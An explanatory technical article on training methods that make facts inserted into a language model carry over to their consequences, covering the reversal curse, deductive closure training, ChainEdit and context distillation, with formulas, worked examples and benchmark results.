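# Training objectives meant to make inserted facts propagate to their consequences

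## What should a model be able to do after it learns a new fact?

A large language model holds its factual knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. The weights stop changing when training ends, so the knowledge in them goes out of date. Developers can put newer information in front of every question, but each query then takes more computation, and the approach becomes impractical for large numbers of facts. The alternative is to write the new fact into the weights. Current methods let the model repeat the fact, but they help much less with questions that depend on it. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that has learned that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister but still struggles with questions about what he might do tomorrow.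 Several newer training objectives are meant to improve answers to such questions.

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that did follow becomes more probable. For a text x₁ … x_T, training lowers a quantity known as the loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

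θ stands for the weights. Pretraining runs this procedure over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning runs it again, briefly, on a small set of chosen texts. To insert a fact this way, someone writes it as a sentence, usually adds paraphrases, and trains the model on them for a few passes.

Weight editing instead computes a targeted change to the model's weights. ROME, an editor from 2022, treats the feed-forward block (MLP) of a transformer layer as a lookup table. It finds the entry for the subject's name and overwrites the value there with a small correction to one matrix. MEND, from the same year, uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to convert the raw fine-tuning gradient into a single weight update.

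### One fact and four questions

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Mara Velling was born in Seoul." She is invented, so the model cannot have learned about her in pretraining. Its answers to four kinds of question then show what it has learned from fine-tuning.

| Kind | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which city is Mara Velling's birthplace? | Seoul |
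| Reversal | Who was born in Seoul? | Mara Velling, among many others |
| Multi-hop consequence | What is the currency of the country where Mara Velling was born? | The South Korean won |
| Contradiction | True or false: Mara Velling was born in Paris. | False |

Propagation means correctly answering questions whose answers follow from the new fact combined with facts the model had already learned. The currency question is the clearest example. The training sentence contains neither "South Korea" nor "won", but the model learned in pretraining that Seoul is in South Korea and that South Koreans pay in won. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it requires combining several facts.

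*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal precisely. A model is coherent if any two statements to which it assigns high probability are logically compatible, so a model that accepts both Seoul and Paris as Velling's only birthplace is incoherent. A model is complete if, whenever it assigns high probability to P and P implies Q, it also assigns high probability to Q. A model that accepts that Velling was born in Seoul, but not that the won is the currency of Velling's birthplace, is therefore incomplete.

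The reversal needs more care than the other three. Millions of people were born in Seoul, so a model that always named Mara Velling when asked who was born there would be wrong. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse, and that a test built that way may reward the wrong behaviour. A test can avoid this by using descriptions that fit only one person, such as "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", or by checking only whether the right name has become more probable than a random one.

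Learning a new fact should also leave the model's answers about other subjects unchanged. A model that now answers "Seoul" for every unfamiliar name passes the paraphrase test only because it gives that answer indiscriminately. The literature uses the term specificity for the degree to which answers about other subjects stay the same.

### What the loss leaves out

For the Velling sentence, the loss term containing the new information is −log p(Seoul | Mara Velling was born in). Lowering it makes "Seoul" more probable after those words. The loss has no term for "won" after a question about currency, or for "Mara Velling" after a mention of Seoul. Training may still change these probabilities, because all of the model's predictions share the same weights, but only as a side effect. Akyürek and colleagues write that standard objectives raise the probability of the training statements, "but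 not necessarily these statements' logical consequences".

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) sketches the same point in terms of the model's internal representations. A gradient update on "A is B" may slightly alter the representation of A so that it contains information about B. It would make sense to alter the representation of B as well, but the gradient depends only on predicting B from A, so the paper calls it "myopic".

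Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove the argument for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention and idealised word vectors. They show that gradient descent on forward facts alone leads to a solution in which the correct reverse answer scores the same as every other candidate of its kind, so the model can only guess. When they add sentences of the form "The name of Alice is Alice", which carry no information about who is married to whom, the correct answer scores higher than the others. The same method raised a pretrained one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals from near zero to 50%. The loss function was the same with and without the added sentences. It seems that many settings of the weights fit a training sentence equally well, and that the surrounding data influences whether training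 arrives at one that also supports the sentence's consequences.

When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with three worked demonstrations, accuracy on reversals was 100% in seven of eight combinations of model size and direction and 96.67% in the other. The model could reason from the fact when it could look it up in the prompt, so the failure is not an inability to reason. This is the reason for the in-context baseline, which is the score of the unmodified model with the fact in its prompt, used as the reference for what training could achieve. If the baseline is high and the fine-tuned model's score is low, the fact was sufficient for the answer and the training failed to make it usable.

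### The gap, measured in 2023 and since

Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, made propagation a separate task. They chose people, events and products that had appeared after the models were trained, inserted a one-sentence definition of each, and asked the models to fill gaps in other sentences about them. For example, given a definition of Brexit as the United Kingdom's withdrawal from the European Union, a model has to complete "Brexit and the end of ___" with "free movement". Their main measure was perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

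GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, started at a perplexity of 38.8 on sentences from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on the definition lowered it to 36.8, while MEND raised it to 48.6. Putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5, but the definition of a random other entity raised it to 55.1, so the improvement depended on the definition's content. Fine-tuning helped more on a subset in which the answer occurs word for word in the definition, lowering perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1, but predicting those answers is closer to repeating the fact than to using it.

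Fine-tuning looks more effective on one of their datasets, which consists of simple multiple-choice questions written by hand, such as how a horror serial called *Dracula* makes a viewer feel. Fine-tuning raised GPT-Neo's accuracy there from 34.1% to 57.7%, close to the 60.0% it reached with the definition in the prompt. But the definition contained the answer in 92 of the 170 questions, and accuracy on questions about other entities fell from 34.1% to 18.3%. I would read this as evidence that fine-tuning on a new fact can help a model make easy inferences from it, while making the model worse at questions about other entities.

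Berglund and colleagues found a starker failure when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Where the training sentences put the description first ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"), the largest version of GPT-3 produced the name from the description in 96.7% of tests, but the description from the name in 0.1%. Where the name came first in training, the figures were 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse, and in reverse the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The training data also presented other celebrities in both orders, so the model had examples of reversal to learn from.

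These models are several generations old, but the reversal failure also appears in newer ones. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity test on Gemini 1.5 Flash and found accuracy near zero after fine-tuning and near the maximum with the whole training set in the prompt. But when the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning alone produced some reversals above chance, perhaps because other training sentences supported the same conclusion. An isolated sentence about Mara Velling has no such support. Having the data in the prompt helped very little on questions about categories for which the training set held only one fact.

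The same pattern appears in newer work on multi-hop questions. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models fine-tuned on single facts recalled them almost perfectly but stayed at chance on questions that combined two or three facts, regardless of model size. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reports a less complete failure for new facts about entities the models already knew. The study used open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Qwen3), which recalled the new fact 97–100% of the time. They scored about 0.30 on two-hop questions that relied on that fact when they couldn't write out intermediate steps. On the same chains built from their original knowledge, they scored 0.51 to 0.54, so part of the difficulty comes from the two-hop format and the rest from how the fact was inserted.

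### How a model reads a fact off a name

A transformer keeps a vector, called a representation, for each input token and updates it layer by layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J use these steps to complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

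Over the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. This enriched vector is the entity representation. When the researchers translated such vectors back into words, the one for "Iron Man" produced "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark", and in the later layers close to half of the 50 top-ranked words were associated with the subject. Switching off a run of early MLPs cut that share by about 88%. Information from the relation ("is owned by") travels to the final token of the prompt, where attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the entity representation. Blocking the final token's access to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by as much as 60%.

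This account is limited because Geva and colleagues studied only questions that the models answered correctly, and because translating internal vectors into words is approximate, especially in early layers. The subject's name also isn't the only source of information about the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that draw candidate answers from the relation words and hardly depend on the subject. These heads might promote city names after "was born in", whoever the sentence is about.

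Before training, the model has no information about Mara Velling's birthplace to add to its representation of her name. Training can make it output "Seoul" in more than one way. It might teach the early layers to add Seoul to the representation at "Velling", where the model could use it to answer any later question. Or it might strengthen a response in layers close to the output to one combination of name and wording, leaving the representation mostly unchanged.

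### Two hypotheses about what training changes

The entity-attached storage hypothesis is that training changes what the model computes when it processes the entity's name, so the model can use the fact to answer many questions it wasn't trained on. The prompt coverage hypothesis is that training only makes the trained question forms trigger the right answer and doesn't affect other forms.

Ordinary benchmark scores are often consistent both with a model having connected a new fact to its consequences and with it having memorised the answers. Suppose the developer trains the model on the sentence about Velling's birth, twenty paraphrases of it, and the currency question with its answer. The model will probably answer "won" to a slightly reworded version of the question. That could be because South Korea has become part of what the model computes when it processes Velling's name, or because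 the model has memorised one more answer.

The hypotheses make different predictions about consequences that training left out, such as the international dialling code of the country where Velling was born. The model already associates South Korea with +82, and no training text about Velling mentions telephones. If the fact is stored at her name in a form that later layers can read, accuracy on such questions should rise towards the in-context baseline. If the prompt coverage hypothesis is right, accuracy should stay where it was before training. A fair test would use many invented people with different birthplaces and check that the model hasn't started answering +82 for everyone.

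Even a good score on unseen questions would not show how a model stores a fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that ordinary next-token training of Gemma-3 4B leaves accuracy on reversals near 0%. Training that hides parts of a sentence and makes the model restore them raised accuracy to 45.0% on the celebrity data. But the model's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse lay far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the difference between those vectors from the difference between the vectors for two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model had probably stored two entries, one for each direction, rather than a single fact it could read both ways, although their classifier could detect only linear relationships. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) looks directly for the location of a fine-tuned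 fact and separates an "enrichment" pathway from a "recall" pathway.

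## How does deductive closure training work, and what did it improve?

In deductive closure training (DCT), which Akyürek and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes out the consequences of a fact, and the developer then trains it on them. This adds the loss terms that fine-tuning on the fact alone leaves out, by changing only the training text and keeping the same loss function.

Deductive closure training (DCT) relies on language models being better at judging how two statements relate than at judging whether either one is true. A model that fails to give Charlie Chaplin's age at death may answer correctly if the prompt mentions that he lived from 1889 to 1977. Prompting requires the model to make this inference for every query, whereas DCT has the model make it once, before training, and then trains the result into the weights. The name comes from logic, where the deductive closure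 of a set of statements is everything that follows from them.

### Writing the consequences

The procedure starts from seed documents. To insert facts, a developer uses them as the seeds. Seeds can also come from a trusted source, or the model can write them itself, in which case some will be false.

For each seed, the model writes implications in response to one prompt and similar-looking claims that contradict the seed in response to another. Both prompts contain a worked example. One is that if Cleopatra was the last active ruler of the Ptolemaic Kingdom of Egypt, then Egypt had a female ruler in that period. For Velling, the model might write "Mara Velling was born in South Korea" as an implication and "Mara Velling was born in Busan" as a contradiction.

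Some of these statements will not follow from the seed, so DCT has an optional double-checking step. The model is given the seed and a generated statement, writes a brief discussion of whether one implies or contradicts the other, and gives a verdict. The statement is kept only if the model is confident in the relation. Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 generated statements by hand and found 74 of them valid. Double-checking kept 33, of which 27 were valid. This raised the share of valid statements from 74% to 82%, but it discarded 47 valid statements along with 20 invalid ones.

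### The consistency step

DCT next decides which statements to treat as true. It gives each statement r a truth value t, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. To estimate how probable each value is, the developer shows the model a few labelled examples ("World War II began in 1965" is false) and compares the probabilities it gives to the words "true" and "false" as the next label. The score of a full assignment T of truth values to the set of statements R is:

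p(T | R) = ∏ⱼ p_LM(tⱼ | rⱼ)

In words, DCT takes the probability the model gives to each statement having its assigned truth value, and multiplies these probabilities together.

A second function, c(T), equals 1 if the assignment is logically consistent and 0 if it isn't. When the seed is true, all its implications must be true and all its contradictions false. When the seed is false, the other statements can take any value. If Velling was really born in Busan, the seed about Seoul is false but its implication about South Korea is still true. If she was born in Paris, the seed and the contradiction about Busan are both false. DCT picks the most probable assignment among the consistent ones:

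T* = arg max_T c(T) · p(T | R)

Suppose the model gives a seed a 0.6 probability of being true, an implication 0.9 and a contradiction 0.2. If the seed is true, the implication has to be true and the contradiction false, so the score is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. If the seed is false, the other two can take whichever value is more probable, and the best score is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288. DCT keeps the seed because the first score is higher.

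If the model instead assigns the implication a probability of only 0.3, "seed true" scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144, while "seed false" scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. DCT relabels the seed as false, even though the model assigned it a 0.6 probability of being true on its own.

An implication that the model rates as likely true multiplies both scores by the same number, so it adds no support for the seed. Only an implication rated likely false or a contradiction rated likely true changes the scores relative to each other, and the change always counts against the seed. The step can therefore change a seed from true to false, but not the reverse.

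Finally, DCT fine-tunes the model on the statements it has marked as true:

arg max_θ Σᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ log p_θ(rᵢⱼ)

Here i indexes the seeds and j indexes the statements belonging to each seed. This is the usual objective of making the training text more probable, except that statements with t = 0 drop out of the sum. In fact-checking tasks, the developer can still use the rejected statements by training the model to answer "False" when asked to verify them.

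The procedure is simpler for inserting facts. The developer declares the seed true, which leaves only one consistent assignment, with every implication true and every contradiction false. The truth probabilities are ignored, which makes sense because a model that hasn't yet learned where Velling was born can't be expected to assign the consequences a high probability either. But choosing the assignment now only removes statements that conflict with the seed, so it can't catch an implication that doesn't follow. Given the made-up fact that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model generated the statement that Billups was born in Finland. Training on that statement inserts another claim, which the developer never asked for.

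### What the proof covers

It may seem surprising that a model can become more accurate by training on its own text. Akyürek and colleagues prove that it can under certain conditions, for a simplified version of DCT in which the model writes one implication per seed, skips the consistency step and trains to convergence on an unlimited number of seeds. They treat each statement as a question with an answer. Let q be a question, a* its correct answer, and (q₀, a₀) the seed question and answer from which the model generated q. After training, the probability of the correct answer is:

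p_DCT(a* | q) = Σ p_LM(a* | q, q₀, a₀) · p(a₀ | q₀, q) · p(q₀ | q)

The sum runs over all possible seeds. It means that the trained model, without a seed in its prompt, answers q the way the original model did on average with one.

The proof then assumes that the seed's answer is correct with probability at least p*, and that a correct seed in the prompt multiplies the average probability of answering q correctly by at least 1/p*. If p* is 0.8, for example, and the model originally gave the correct answer a probability of 0.40, a correct seed has to raise this to at least 0.50. Under these assumptions, training doesn't lower the probability of the correct answer, and raises it if the seed helps by more than the minimum.

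A developer who inserts a fact stipulates that the seed is correct, so p* is 1 and the fact only has to help when it is in the prompt. This links DCT to the in-context baseline, because DCT can train into the weights what the model could already work out from the prompt. But the proof covers only questions that the model generates. If the model never writes anything about the dialling code of Velling's country of birth, the proof doesn't cover that question. The theorem would also hold for a model that had memorised a long list of answers.

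### Which steps matter for fact-checking

Akyürek and colleagues ran all their experiments on Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Their most detailed comparison of DCT's steps uses CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known entities.

With four labelled examples in the prompt, the model classified 71.7% of the claims correctly. It then generated 93 distinct seeds. Training on these alone, labelled with their most likely truth values according to the model, raised accuracy to 80.0%. Adding implications and contradictions and applying the consistency step raised it to 83.5%, but the gain over seeds alone was not statistically significant. Without the consistency step, accuracy was 77.5%, so the extra statements seem to help only if the bad ones are removed.

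Double-checking made almost no difference in that experiment (83.7% accuracy), but it helped when the model generated more text. In another version, the model wrote statements related to each of the 1,371 unlabelled test claims and trained on them, which gave 84.5% accuracy. When Akyürek and colleagues added implications and contradictions of these statements, accuracy fell to 80.3%, and double-checking raised it to 85.5%.

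DCT also made the model less likely to contradict itself. CREAK has 250 pairs of similar claims, with only one true claim in each pair, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Before training, the model accepted both claims in 34.4% of pairs. That fell to 19.2% after DCT and to 12.0% after a version that used contradictions but not implications.

These gains are on facts the model may have learned in pretraining, and much of the benefit appears to come from the consistency step. That step does little when the seed is fixed as true, so results on inserted facts depend mostly on the text the model generates.

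### Inserting facts

To test insertion, Akyürek and colleagues used questions from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from chains of facts. An edit changes one or more facts in a chain, often to something false, and the model has to give the answer that follows from the edited chain.

The ordinary prompt for implications didn't draw much on the model's other knowledge, so Akyürek and colleagues designed another to produce what they call correlative implications. The model lists five facts related to the new fact, then combines them with it. In the prompt's worked example, the new fact is that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia. The related facts are Russia's language, head of state, continents, capital and currency, and one of the implications is "The capital of Stephen Hawking's home country is Moscow". For Velling, the model would first recall that South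 Korea uses the won and then write that the currency of her home country is the won. Akyürek and colleagues judged that 33% of these statements brought in new information from the model, compared with 24% of ordinary implications. Only about a third of each kind followed strictly from the edit.

The model then turned each statement into a question-answer pair for training. The table gives accuracy on multi-hop questions after training on different numbers of edits.

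| Method | 10 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 9.0% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuning on continuations | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 11.7% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| DCT, ordinary implications | 20.0% | 20.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| DCT, correlative implications | 41.7% | 29.4% | 25.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
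| DCT, both kinds | 30.0% | 35.6% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

MEMIT extends the weight editor ROME to many facts at once. MeLLo stores the edits outside the model, without changing the weights, and looks them up while the model works through a question step by step.

DCT with correlative implications did far better than the other training methods at ten edits. The estimate is rough because a run has only about 30 test questions, three per edit, and in MQuAKE those three are paraphrases of one another. The standard error is 5 percentage points, which still leaves a large gap to fine-tuning. However, Akyürek and colleagues didn't report Llama-2's score with the edited facts in its prompt, so it's unclear how much of the achievable improvement 41.7% represents.

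According to the DCT paper's appendix, the "continuations" baseline has the model write continuations with the edit in its prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes it on that text. The main text instead presents the baseline as context distillation, the method of Padmanabhan and colleagues, which trains a model to make the same predictions without a prompt as it makes with one. Akyürek and colleagues chose the simpler version because it scored higher than distillation on MQuAKE. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how DCT compares with context distillation on other tasks.

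### Why accuracy falls as edits accumulate

With correlative implications, accuracy fell from 41.7% at ten edits to 14.2% at a hundred and 12.3% at a thousand. Errors in the benchmark may explain part of the fall. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (2025), Zhong, Lu and colleagues audited a widely used subset of 3,000 cases and found that an edit from one case can make the listed answer to another case wrong. This affected 14 cases in a sample of 100, 265 in a sample of 1,000, and 998 when all 3,000 cases were edited together, a figure *DeepEdit* (2024) had already reported. MQuAKE's creators corrected their subset in September 2024, after the DCT experiments.

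These errors can't explain most of the fall. If the 26.5% rate applied to the 1,000-edit test and DCT got every affected question wrong, removing those questions would raise its score only from 12.3% to about 17%. Most of the fall had also happened by 100 edits, where the audit found far fewer errors. MeLLo's score on the same questions fell only from 15.3% to 11.4%.

A more likely cause is that DCT handles each seed separately and generates the related facts with the model as it was before training. One MQuAKE case changes the creator of WALL-E to James Watt and moves the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The employer of WALL-E's creator should therefore now have its headquarters in Beijing. But when the model generates consequences of the WALL-E edit, it would still place the university in Glasgow, and DCT would train it on that wrong answer. The more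 facts a developer changes at once, the more often one edit will contradict the background knowledge used for another. Interference between many updates to a small set of LoRA weights could also contribute. Akyürek and colleagues didn't run an experiment that separates these causes.

### How much of the test was in the training text?

DCT trains the model on generated consequences, which may include the ones MQuAKE tests, so a high MQuAKE score is weak evidence of entity-attached storage. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their reversal test, where a prompt tailored to the benchmark "could trivially re-generate all the test examples", so they used their general prompt, with the Cleopatra example, for that test.

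For MQuAKE, DCT used prompts written for the benchmark. The Hawking example asks for the head of state, continent, capital and language of a person's country, and MQuAKE has question templates for all four. The prompt that turns statements into questions includes the example "What is the capital of the country where Priyanka Chopra is from?" One MQuAKE question asks for the capital of the country where Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, holds citizenship. If an edit changed Moore's citizenship, DCT would probably generate almost the same question and train the model on its answer.

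This also complicates the comparison between the two kinds of implication. In the worked example for ordinary implications, two of the five statements need a further fact about Russia, such as who its head of state is, while all five do in the correlative example. The correlative prompt may work better because listing the related facts first makes the model's inferences more accurate, or because the prompt produces more questions like those in the test. Akyürek and colleagues didn't count how many MQuAKE answers appeared in the generated text, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

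They did estimate the overlap for reversals. The table compares accuracy on reversed questions with the share of training statements that the model itself reversed while generating implications.

| Order in the training statement | Fine-tuning | Continuations | DCT | Statements reversed during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 2.2% | 7.1% | 48.3% | 22% |
| Person, then description | 3.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% | 6% |
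| Description, then person | 3.0% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 43% |

For parents and children, accuracy is 26 points higher than the share in the last column, which could not happen if the model had only memorised the reversals it generated during DCT. Training on some reversed pairs may help the model reverse others. But these pairs are about real celebrities, such as Jennifer Lawrence and her mother, so Llama-2 may have learned some of the answers in pretraining, and DCT may have made them easier to retrieve.

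By contrast, when the description came first, the model reversed 43% of the statements but answered only 15.7% of the reversed questions. This is partly because the scoring required it to reproduce a whole description word for word. When the person came first, the model rarely wrote a reversal and improved little, and fine-tuning on continuations did much better than DCT. The shares in the last column are approximate, because they come from a hand-checked sample of about 350 generated texts across all the experiments. They suggest that a general prompt leaves large gaps in coverage, and that accuracy is low where those gaps are largest.

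By contrast, *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), which trains the newer Qwen3 model on multi-step questions, reports separate results for unseen questions on MQuAKE and on a set of fictional biographies. On the biographies, the model could use the new facts in step-by-step reasoning even though it was trained only on final answers.

### Taking the consequences from rules

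*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also adds a fact's consequences to the update, but derives them from explicit rules. It searches Wikidata, a public database of facts, for relations that often connect the same pairs of entities. For example, if a person was born in a city and the city belongs to a country, the person is often a national of that country. This produced 3,120 candidate rules. A language model then rated how generally each rule holds, and ChainEdit kept those it rated "true" or "usually true". The full version also includes some selection by hand, which made little difference to the results.

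The rules become templates, and one for birthplace edits might set the person's nationality to the country of the new birthplace. After the edit about Mara Velling, the system would query the model for the country Seoul is in, receive "South Korea", and form the fact that Velling is South Korean. An existing editing method then inserts both facts together. The templates determine which kinds of consequence to derive, whereas in DCT the model chooses them, but the model still supplies the missing facts.

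Dong and colleagues tested ChainEdit on RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks which of a model's other answers change after an edit. Its logical generalization part covers facts that should change because of a logical relation, such as who the First Lady is after an edit to the president. On this part, using Llama-3-8B, MEMIT scored 18.6% alone and 58.7% with ChainEdit, while LoRA fine-tuning rose from 23.7% to 65.7%. *SUIT* (2025), a paper on another editing method, reports a similarly low 18.8% for MEMIT and 25.7% for its own method on 100 edits from the same part of the benchmark.

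A model could fail these questions because it lacks the other fact it needs, so Dong and colleagues made a version of the benchmark that leaves out questions whose background facts the model hasn't learned. On this version, MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT that handles several edits to the same subject better, scored 19.5% on its own and 71.0% with ChainEdit. Even when the models had both facts, they rarely combined them until the derived fact was part of the edit.

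But the rules target the same relations that RippleEdits tests, so the derived facts often contain the tested answers. The benchmark's other questions give some idea of whether the gains extend beyond those facts. On questions that require chaining the edited fact with another one, LoRA improved from 41.7% to 51.0%, much less than its 42-point gain on logical generalization. MEMIT improved only from 34.3% to 37.4%, and its accuracy on questions that use another name for the subject fell from 75.7% to 65.8%. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the benefit came from the added facts themselves, with limited transfer to other questions.

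ChainEdit kept more of its gains than DCT as the number of edits grew. With MEMIT-Merge on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, logical generalization fell from 61.0% with two edits at a time to 52.1% with a hundred. Without ChainEdit, it stayed between about 21% and 22%. DCT lost about two-thirds of its accuracy between ten and a hundred edits, but on a different benchmark and model. Dong and colleagues didn't use MQuAKE because they thought its questions tested joining simple chains of facts, so there is no direct comparison.

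Rules can't always determine which fact should change. Siblings usually share a father, so if an edit makes Alice the sister of Carol, either Alice's father or Carol's must change. ChainEdit can represent both options, but something else has to choose between them. A database also won't contain every useful relation, and Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the set of rules expands.

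Later work has built on explicit consequences. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) questions whether small gradient updates can carry logical consequences by themselves, and studies how a model's representations would need to be structured for an update to a fact to carry over to its negation and converse. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses ChainEdit's method to choose the facts that should change with an edit, and adds a second set of facts that the update must leave unchanged.

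## How does context distillation move a prompt's content into the weights?

Context distillation trains a model to match the predictions it makes when a fact is in its prompt, whereas deductive closure training and ChainEdit can only train a model on consequences that someone, or the model itself, has written down. With "Mara Velling was born in Seoul" in its prompt, a model predicts many later words differently, such as the name of the language she grew up speaking. The developer runs two copies of the model on the same text, one with the fact in its prompt (the teacher) and one without it (the student), and trains the student to make the same predictions as the teacher.

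### From instructions to facts

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt contained example conversations and was meant to improve the model's style of answering, not to add facts. The transfer set, the texts on which the student has to match the teacher, came from an ordinary training corpus.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) used a different prompt for each task. The teacher received a task description with worked examples, while the student received only the input. Across ten language tasks, the student's score on a measure of word overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, closing about three-quarters of the gap to the teacher's 43.4. Snell and colleagues also distilled step-by-step addition by letting the teacher write out its working and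 training the student to give only the final answer.

### Distilling a definition

In 2023, Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the idea to new facts. They begin with a one-sentence definition of an entity. In one of their two main datasets, this is the first sentence of the entity's Wikipedia article. A generator model then writes five continuations of the definition, each up to 40 tokens long, and these form the transfer set. The generator is either the model they want to update or GPT-3.5, a much stronger model from OpenAI. If a continuation doesn't mention the entity, they put the entity's name at the front.

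For Velling, the definition might be "Mara Velling is a composer born in Seoul", and one continuation might be "Mara Velling grew up speaking Korean and took up the piano at five". The teacher processes the definition followed by the continuation, and the student processes only the continuation. Each produces a probability distribution over the next token at every position. Training changes the student's weights to bring its distributions closer to the teacher's, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

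The loss for one continuation is:

L = 1/(N − ℓ) · Σⱼ KL( p_T(· | d, c₁ … cⱼ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | c₁ … cⱼ₋₁) ),  for j = ℓ+1, …, N

Here d is the definition, c₁ … c_N are the tokens of the continuation, and ℓ is the position where the entity's name ends. p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's distributions. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are at one position:

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σᵥ p_T(v) · ln( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

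The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and weights each term by the teacher's probability for that token, which makes it the forward KL. The penalty is therefore largest when the student gives a low probability to a token to which the teacher gives a high probability.

Consider the word after "Mara Velling grew up speaking", and suppose that only "Korean", "English" and "French" are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The divergence is:

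0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 1.11 − 0.14 − 0.14 ≈ 0.83 nats

The definition doesn't contain the word "Korean", but the teacher favours that word because it combines the definition with what it learned about Seoul in pretraining. The loss trains the student to produce the result of that inference directly.

Velling's birthplace doesn't help predict the age that comes after "took up the piano at", so the teacher and student might both give "five", "six" and "seven" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Every ratio in the sum is then 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is zero.

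Before comparing the two distributions, Padmanabhan and colleagues flatten them by halving the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. In the first example, the teacher's distribution would become roughly (0.59, 0.21, 0.21) and the student's (0.26, 0.37, 0.37). Less likely words then have more influence on the loss.

### Why the loss starts after the name

Suppose a continuation begins "Among the young composers of Asia, Mara Velling stands out". The teacher's prompt contains a definition of an Asian composer, so the teacher assigns a high probability to this kind of text from the first word. At the first word, the student has no input that indicates whom the text is about. It could match the teacher only by treating texts in general as likely to be about Asian composers.

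Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore don't train on any tokens before the end of the name, because doing so would "risk making broad updates to the model". Once the full name is in the input, it distinguishes this text from others, so the student can learn to change its predictions only when the name is present.

This choice also means that every prediction in the loss comes after the name, so the student isn't trained to produce "Mara Velling" from a description alone. Like ordinary fine-tuning, the method doesn't train reversals directly.

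### What the loss selects for

Fine-tuning on the same continuation treats each word in it as the only right answer, so the target is 1 for that word and 0 for all others. Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as targets instead. In both methods, the update to a word's raw score is proportional to the target minus the student's current probability. Before any flattening, distillation therefore pushes "Korean" up by 0.6 and the other two languages down by 0.3 each. If the word in the text is "Korean", fine-tuning pushes the scores in the same directions, up by 0.8 and down by 0.4 each.

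Distillation and fine-tuning differ on the age at which Velling took up the piano. Distillation leaves those predictions alone, while fine-tuning pushes "five" up by 0.5, which trains an invented detail into the weights. Over a very large number of continuations sampled from the teacher, "six" and "seven" would also turn up and these pushes would cancel out, but with five continuations they don't. Snell and colleagues give the same reason for matching distributions, writing that training on single sampled words "results in noisy gradients".

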